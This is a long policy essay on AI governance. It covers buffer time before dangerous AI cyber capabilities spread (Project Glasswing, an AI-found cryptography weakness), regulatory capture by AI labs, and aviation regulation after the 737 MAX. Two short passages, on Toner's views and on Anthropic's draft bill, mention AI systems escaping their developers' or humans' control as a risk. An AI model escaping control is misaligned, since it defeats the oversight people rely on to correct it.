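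Delaying wide availability lengthens a buffer, and so does seeing the danger sooner. Suppose a hacking skill appears in a frontier model today and in an open-weight model six months later, while hospitals need 15 months to replace vulnerable equipment. The hospitals will finish nine months too late. If testers had foreseen the skill six months earlier, and developers of open models had held back for three months, the hospitals would have had just enough time. Toner supports limited delays of this kind. Pacing could also add time if followers slow down too.

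*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Against cyberattacks on hospitals, avoidance could mean prosecuting criminal gangs so that fewer of them try, defense could mean fixing the software so that attempts fail, and remedy could mean keeping backups so that a successful attack does less damage. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to limits on AI development. Those limits become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they also block beneficial uses.

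### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something like this in 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, the company gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation |
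| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations |
| June 9 | The public, to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards; Glasswing partners, to Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
| October | More vetted cybersecurity teams, to models with reduced safeguards |

In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The partners quickly found flaws, more than 10,000 of them serious, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*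 (2026).

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos wasn't really better than other models at finding flaws.

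The later figures are also discouraging, though easy to misread. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) noted that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the fixes that companies like Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

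At the end of November, Anthropic reported a higher figure, 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If maintainers made all those fixes after April 7, they averaged about 80 a month and would need more than four and a half years to fix the rest at that rate. The true rate may be higher, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

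The head start was much shorter than that. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that OpenAI had a similar model within about six weeks of Glasswing's launch. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. These tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but they measure attacks on undefended networks, so they don't settle Schneier's complaint about finding flaws.

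The public got a model of this class after nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. The safeguards on the public version were meant to restrict its hacking skills. A few days later, the government restricted Fable 5. A notice from Anthropic shows that the order also suspended access to Mythos 5, so defenders temporarily lost their newest model too.

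Defenders face a later deadline when open-weight models reach Mythos Preview's level. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Judging by the lag measured in October, the best open-weight models may have been close to Mythos Preview's level by then.

The small number of developers clearly made this head start possible. One company could hold back its model, and for a few weeks no competitor seems to have had one as capable. If 60 companies had reached this level together, at least one would probably have released its model. The head start was probably long enough for large companies to fix many of the worst flaws in their own products, but too short for volunteer maintainers to do the same.

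VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, or most of the flaws may never have been attractive to attackers.

### A weakness in cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set up but very hard for an outsider to solve. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, rather than just fix a single program.

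The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it rests on different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses.

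On December 2, the National Security Agency had already told operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up the switch immediately, while a joint statement with other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. That same week, Anthropic had also published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

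Only a few organizations know the details of the discovery. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't share everything (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

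Two companies and one government can keep a secret like this much more easily than dozens of companies could. But both companies made such a discovery within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. In their statement, the companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

Outsiders can't say how long the head start will be, because the discovery dates are secret and a practical attack may still be far off. Suppose another country's researchers find the weaknesses and a way to use them at the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished switching at least six months earlier. A British organization that waited until the official deadline for its highest-priority systems, the end of 2030, would be exposed for three years. Britain has not changed that deadline, but Whitehouse insisted that it isn't optional.

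Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so they can read it later. If a spy copies hospital records sent in 2026 that must stay secret until 2040, better encryption in 2027 won't protect them.

Even so, defenders are better prepared here than they were for Glasswing. The American standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. A few months' warning is much more useful when the replacement already exists. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the best measure of readiness is how easily an organization can swap one algorithm for another, an ability that would also help if the new methods fail.

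### How to use the time

Governments could spend a buffer in several ways.

| Use | Why start while developers are few | What lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The best models can go to defenders first | Safer software | New models find new flaws |
| Biodefense | Tests can give early warning | Screening, vaccines, disease monitoring | Slow and expensive |
| Government testing | A small staff can learn from every developer | Skilled staff and better tests | Tests may miss dangers |
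| Reporting rules | A regulator can question each developer | A regular flow of warnings | Companies may report late or too little |
| Treaty verification | Inspectors can focus on a few large sites | Methods ready for a later agreement | States may refuse inspections |

Patching is the most urgent measure but perhaps the least lasting, because next year's models may be able to break into software that is safe from today's. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year.

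Biodefense takes longer, so it has to start earlier. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI warned that its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, was close to giving meaningful help, so by her reckoning the buffer began nearly two years ago. Much of this work remains to be done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found efforts to make society more resilient uneven and largely untested, although some cybersecurity measures were relatively mature.

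Testing capacity and reporting rules can give earlier warning of each new danger, though they don't stop attacks themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, but the incident rules in the American state laws probably wouldn't have required them to, because discovering a weakness doesn't injure anyone. A rule meant to lengthen buffers would require developers to report a dangerous capability confidentially when they find it, not only after something goes wrong.

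Toner doubts that special features in chips could keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. These features still need much more technical work, and a treaty can use them only if that work is done by the time the two governments are ready to sign.

### Rules that lapse or tighten

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A ratchet clause automatically makes a rule stricter after a specified event, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test. Both could help laws keep up with a technology that spreads quickly.

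Suppose a law lets developers sell models with a certain hacking skill only to vetted customers. Once an open-weight model with the same skill has been available for six months, the restriction burdens honest buyers and does little to stop criminals, so it could lapse. The same event could trigger stricter security requirements for power companies, which would then face many more attackers with that skill. But a company that disliked the sales restriction could end it by publishing such a model itself. Separate limits on publishing, or requiring a regulator's decision before the restriction lapses, would make this harder.

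Expiry dates are simpler, but they don't always end emergency powers. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates can also end rules that their supporters still consider necessary, as happened in 2004 when a federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired after ten years. For AI, lawmakers could require an independent review before any renewal, and let rules for the newest models continue while restrictions on older capabilities expire.

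### Who gets the head start?

Early access favors the organizations that a laboratory or government chooses. All of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and many were already among the world's richest companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the project's roughly 200 partners were about one in a thousand of that group.

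Anthropic can reply that fixing widely used software protects far more people than just the partners. It estimated that, for most of the organizations added in June, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to start with them, but it doesn't justify letting one company decide who qualifies. Publishing the criteria and reserving places for poorer countries and volunteer maintainers would make the choice fairer.

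A laboratory may also have commercial reasons to prolong restricted access. Claude Mythos Preview's listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though credits covered much of the early use. Governments might keep asking for more time while doing little to prepare. One remedy is to attach a deadline and a list of required defenses to each delay, so that people can see whether anyone is using the time to prepare.

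Broader access might speed up defense. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The fixes suggest that many defenders can make good use of a weaker model, and Anthropic's explanation suggests that more money for maintainers may matter as much as access to the best one.

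Broad access gives attackers the same model, though, and they need only one unfixed flaw. For software, widening access in stages therefore seems sensible, starting with the defenders who can protect the most people and moving quickly to the rest. This works less well for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Toner also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. For dangers like these, a short head start is much less useful than keeping the capability from spreading or delaying its development.

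## Do a few large firms end up controlling their regulator?

Having only a few AI developers makes it easier for the government and the industry to influence each other. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. If AI developers captured their regulator, its rules could apply to all of them and still fail to protect the public, because the developers would get the rules they wanted.

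### Why small industries are good at lobbying

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a weaker safety rule would save an industry $600 million a year and cost 300 million people $3 each, or $900 million in total. A campaign for the weaker rule costs $10 million. If six firms share the savings equally, each gains $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign by itself. With 600 firms, each would gain $1 million, and none would do so. Hardly anyone will spend a week fighting over $3, so the weaker rule may win even though it does more harm than good.

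George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can do things they can't, such as keeping out new competitors. Later researchers argued that an industry can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries that change fast, have concentrated resources and know much more than their regulators. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. But Olson's argument is strongest when firms want the same thing, and AI developers often want different things.

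### Money, expertise and shared outlook

Companies can influence officials with money, through campaign spending or the prospect of a well-paid job. They can also influence them through expertise, because a regulator that doesn't understand the technology has to rely on the companies' information and hire their former staff. American aviation officials, for instance, let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Officials who admire technology executives, or go to the same events, may also adopt their views without anyone offering them anything.

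None of this is necessarily capture, since a regulator has to learn from the companies it oversees. Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry sought the change and probably caused much of it. By this test, a regulator isn't captured just because it adopts a company's good idea or writes a bad rule on its own.

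### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank researchers in the United States, Britain and the EU. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

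Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies can direct officials' attention to some risks and away from others, such as military and police uses, or present their own voluntary policies as a model for legislation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and companies withholding information or sharing it selectively came up in nine. Influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten. One interviewee asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

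Most interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hurt competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to match them.

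Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not random. They held the interviews in January and February 2024, before the EU or any American state was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Donations and gifts came up as an important influence in only four interviews, which would be surprising today.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a much harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The count is good evidence that companies try hard to influence policy, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or whether the public is worse off when they do.

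### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their leaders became major political donors in 2025 and 2026. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal election records to track two rival networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and from investors in the company. Public First, which favors tighter regulation, launched a few months later to counter it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

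The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. Bores lost in June. Super PACs on both sides of the dispute were also active in state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

These sums are large in politics but small for frontier developers. Anthropic spends an estimated $50.7 million on compute and infrastructure about every half day.

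The networks then became more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Olson's argument depends on the public paying little attention, so a small industry loses some of its advantage when voters are angry.

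Voters can't easily see who is trying to persuade them, though. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The ads themselves may not show who is behind them either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

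AI companies also lobby against each other. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill.

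This rivalry probably gives the public some protection, because each company has a reason to point out flaws in the other's proposals. The protection is weakest where the companies agree, since no other group can spend as much to oppose them.

### Three plans for regulation

By mid-July 2026, each of the three leading laboratories, or its chief executive, had published a plan for regulating frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and a framework from Anthropic (2026) came out in June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed on July 14 with a proposal modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers.

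| | Hassabis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A new standards body | CAISI, the government's testing center, and certified outside assessors | Outside evaluators, and ideally a government agency later |
| Who pays | The leading laboratories | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire yearly auditors | Preferably government or a common industry fund |
| Power to stop a release | None at first; later, models must pass | None | Yes, possibly only through a court |

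The plans agree that outsiders should test frontier models and that the United States should lead. Constantin (2026) points out in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the plans disagree mainly about how much power the government should have.

All three go further than current federal law, so they don't look like simple attempts to avoid regulation, but their details could still favor the companies. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer may release a model if CAISI misses a legal deadline for evaluating it. That prevents a slow agency from blocking useful products indefinitely. But developers would also face less scrutiny if Congress underfunded CAISI, so they would have less reason to support a larger budget.

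Hassabis's plan relies on the developers' money, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent members would hold most of the board seats. FINRA's record is not encouraging. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former enforcement chief who considered FINRA's fines too low and said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it isn't neutral, since it advises law firms that handle securities lawsuits.

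### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

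Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each laboratory and its frontier models. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the release. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Illinois has a similar rule for auditors' fees, which prevents a company from paying only for favorable results but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. In its June framework, Anthropic warned about this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Suppose four evaluators each miss 20% of serious problems and a fifth misses 80%. If every developer hires the fifth, 80% of serious problems go undetected. If an agency assigns the five at random, that falls to 32% on average.

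The draft would also stop any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. It would probably prevent a repeat of the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Such a limit serves a company's interests, but the public also has an interest in preventing officials from shutting down a product arbitrarily. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the Fable 5 episode that Congress urgently needs to pass a legal framework for the most dangerous models.

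The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's framework accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represents the framework, but the draft appears weaker than the framework on how evaluators get paid.

### Could only the incumbents afford the rules?

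Critics have accused the leading laboratories of using safety to protect themselves from competition. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. In September 2026 Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned against "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*.

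Some of these critics have interests of their own. When LeCun made his accusation, Meta was publishing the weights of its models, which strict rules might have prevented. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make accusations of capture for their own benefit, but a self-interested accusation can still be true.

The critics are right that compliance costs can favor large companies. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, 4% for one that earns $500 million, and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Incumbents could also shape the required tests around methods they already use. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy to follow for a company that sells access over the internet but impossible for one that publishes its models' weights.

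A 2021 study for the European Commission supports part of this argument. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That would be 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a startup that brings in €2 million a year. For a developer that spends €1 billion a year on research, it would be at most 0.03% of that spending.

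But the European estimate is for rules on uses of AI such as hiring, which apply to small companies too. Rules for frontier developers can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup below both financial limits would pay nothing. For one just at the research limit, $20 million would be 2% of its research budget, which is unlikely to decide whether it can compete. Covering only the largest developers therefore answers much of the accusation.

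Leading the Future, a network funded by OpenAI's president and investors, opposed tighter regulation. Its spending is also hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents as a group want strict rules to keep out competitors. This doesn't rule out corrosive capture, which most of the experts in Wei's interviews were more worried about.

The exemption might not last either. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If that happens, a $20 million rule could become a serious barrier for small developers, and incumbents would have helped design it.

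### How to recognize capture

Most AI rules are so new that there is little evidence yet about how regulators treat the companies they oversee, but some recent political decisions can be checked against Carpenter and Moss's test.

| Decision in 2026 | Did policy move toward the industry? | Did the industry cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Yes, early government access fell from up to 90 days to 30 | Sacks, a technology investor, reportedly raised concerns |
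| Restriction of Claude Fable 5 | No, it hurt a leading developer | A call from Amazon's chief executive was apparently one cause |
| Stalled Senate AI bill | Partly, since binding rules did not advance | Disagreements with Anthropic reportedly put the bill on hold |

The executive order comes closest to regulatory capture. But nobody has shown that a laboratory asked Sacks to intervene, and people disagree about whether 90 days of government access would have been better for the public. A long wait can also hold back useful products and defensive tools.

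Anthropic reportedly pushed for one stricter rule and one weaker one in a Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report that the company wanted to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. If the report is right, a single developer had enough influence to hold up a bill that the Senate's majority leader was negotiating, whether or not it used that influence well.

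Stronger evidence would come from how regulators behave over several years. A regulator might repeatedly find violations at the largest developers but fine only smaller ones. Against the advice of its own staff, it might raise a threshold just enough to exempt a company that had asked for the change. Or it might keep using tests that every leading model passes, even after outside researchers have shown that the tests miss serious dangers. Investigators would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a shortage of staff.

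### Safeguards

Public funding reduces a regulator's dependence on the companies it oversees. The House draft released in June would give CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A Bipartisan Blockbuster Bill on AI*. At $1 million each, that would pay for 100 engineers, with nothing left for computing or other staff. Industry money can also work if the law sets the amount and the companies can't withhold it, as with the charges in New York and Illinois. Such charges are safer than letting each developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

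Records of meetings, donations and draft laws would help outsiders see who influenced a decision. The public learned about Anthropic's draft only because somebody gave it to Politico. Lawmakers could publish any bill text a company sends them. But most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and donors can easily make a public record less informative, as the Delaware corporations show.

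Governments can also make officials wait before joining a company they have regulated, or keep new officials out of decisions about a former employer. Stricter limits could exclude many AI experts, because so many have worked for a leading laboratory. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. Banning everyone with industry experience might leave a regulator more dependent on what the companies tell it, since fewer of its staff could check those claims.

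Wei and colleagues therefore also recommend building up expertise in universities, civil society and government, with independent funding and access to computing power. These experts could challenge a company's claims before a regulator relies on them. But they may have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, health-care businesses and media companies. A regulator that listened only to these groups might protect their jobs instead of protecting the public from AI's dangers.

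## What do aviation, medicines and telephones show?

Regulators in other industries have also had to oversee powerful companies that knew more than the regulators did. In aviation, the American regulator let Boeing's employees do most of the approval work on the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, although flying as a whole has become far safer since the 1960s. In medicines, American companies have had to prove since 1962 that their drugs work, and they now pay for most of the government's reviews. In telephones, the American government accepted AT&T's near-monopoly for most of the 20th century and often helped it keep other companies' devices off the network.

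### How an aircraft gets approved

The Federal Aviation Administration approves airliners in stages. To get a type certificate, a manufacturer first has to show that its design meets published safety standards. Another certificate covers production, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

Test flights alone can't show that a new design is safe enough. Airlines worldwide had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). As a rule of thumb, if something has worked n times without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. A new design would therefore need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show from flights alone that it is as safe as the average.

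Engineers estimate how often each part will fail and what would happen next. Regulators generally want any failure that could destroy the plane to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on this sensor alone will go wrong equally often. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, false readings will cause an error on at most one flight in 10 billion. But engineers will add the second sensor only if they have correctly judged how dangerous a false reading would be.

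Checking all this takes more specialists than the FAA has, so the law lets it delegate work to qualified people, including the manufacturer's own employees, who know the product better than any outsider. Aviation authorities around the world use similar arrangements. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and expanded the practice in 2005. Companies were meant to handle routine matters while the FAA stayed directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018.

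### How the system failed with the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. The new version had larger engines, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

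In October 2018, false readings triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, false readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. In a company survey that month, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee's staff found several cases in which these employees had not passed important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts on two other safety issues, the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on Boeing's 787.

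An investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had given MCAS a less critical safety rating, which avoided more complex assessments (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing later made significant changes to the system without pointing them out to the FAA's certification engineers. Part of the problem was inside the FAA, where the flight-test staff knew that MCAS could now act in more situations, but the official in another office who approved removing it from the pilots' manuals did not.

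The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, blames regulatory capture. The 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general is more restrained but in some ways more worrying. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A company can comply with every procedure and still sell a dangerous product if the procedures do not cover the relevant risks. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) says the inspector general's report also concluded that the FAA still had much work to do on certification, even after the changes it had made since the crashes.

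According to the few-actors argument, a regulator with very few firms to watch can inspect each one deeply. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and the FAA had a whole office for overseeing it but handed most of that work back to the company. Having few firms makes deep inspection possible, but a regulator still needs the staff and the will to do it.

The FAA also hesitated after the first crash. It estimated in a risk analysis that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Foreign regulators were a useful check because they could act without waiting for the FAA, the regulator closest to Boeing.

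### What the FAA changed afterward

The FAA took over the final safety checks on every new Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and on every 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2026), the two had comparable findings over eight months, and in July 2026 it gave the whole job back to Boeing.

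This was a sensible way to test whether a company's inspectors were as strict as the government's. But Boeing knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful while it lasted. The test also covered only checks on finished planes, whereas the FAA had missed the danger of MCAS when it approved the design.

The FAA did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems for a newer version, the MAX-7. It approved the design in August 2026 after almost a decade of review, according to another FAA statement (2026). The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to existing designs, which is how MCAS got into the MAX.

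The FAA's penalties had been weak before the crashes. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million for safety and quality problems and risked another $24 million if it didn't improve. Its gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018. After a panel blew off a MAX in midair in January 2024, the FAA instead limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the limit had risen from 38 a month to 47 by the summer of 2026. A production limit can cost a company far more than a fine, and the regulator can relax it gradually as quality improves.

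### Why did flying get so much safer?

Despite these failures, aviation's long-term safety record is excellent. In *Study*, MIT News reports research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra which found that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Some years are still bad. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, and two crashes caused more than 77% of them.

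Barnett credits better technology, extensive training, and rigorous work by organizations such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, but the study did not test what caused the trend. It also found that the risk in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times as high as in the safest. Airlines in both groups buy many of the same models of plane, which suggests that much of the improvement came from how airlines, airports and national authorities operate, and that safety depends on more than approving designs.

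Airlines also have a lot of experience to learn from, with 38.7 million flights in 2025 and 51 accidents, few of them fatal. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and approves aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, so the board can criticize the FAA without criticizing its own decisions. Investigations in many other countries are worse. IATA found that only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met international obligations.

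### Medicines and the burden of proof

The drug industry is much less concentrated than aircraft manufacturing, but it has one of the strictest approval systems of any industry. That system developed after two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A 1938 law required companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but they could normally start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

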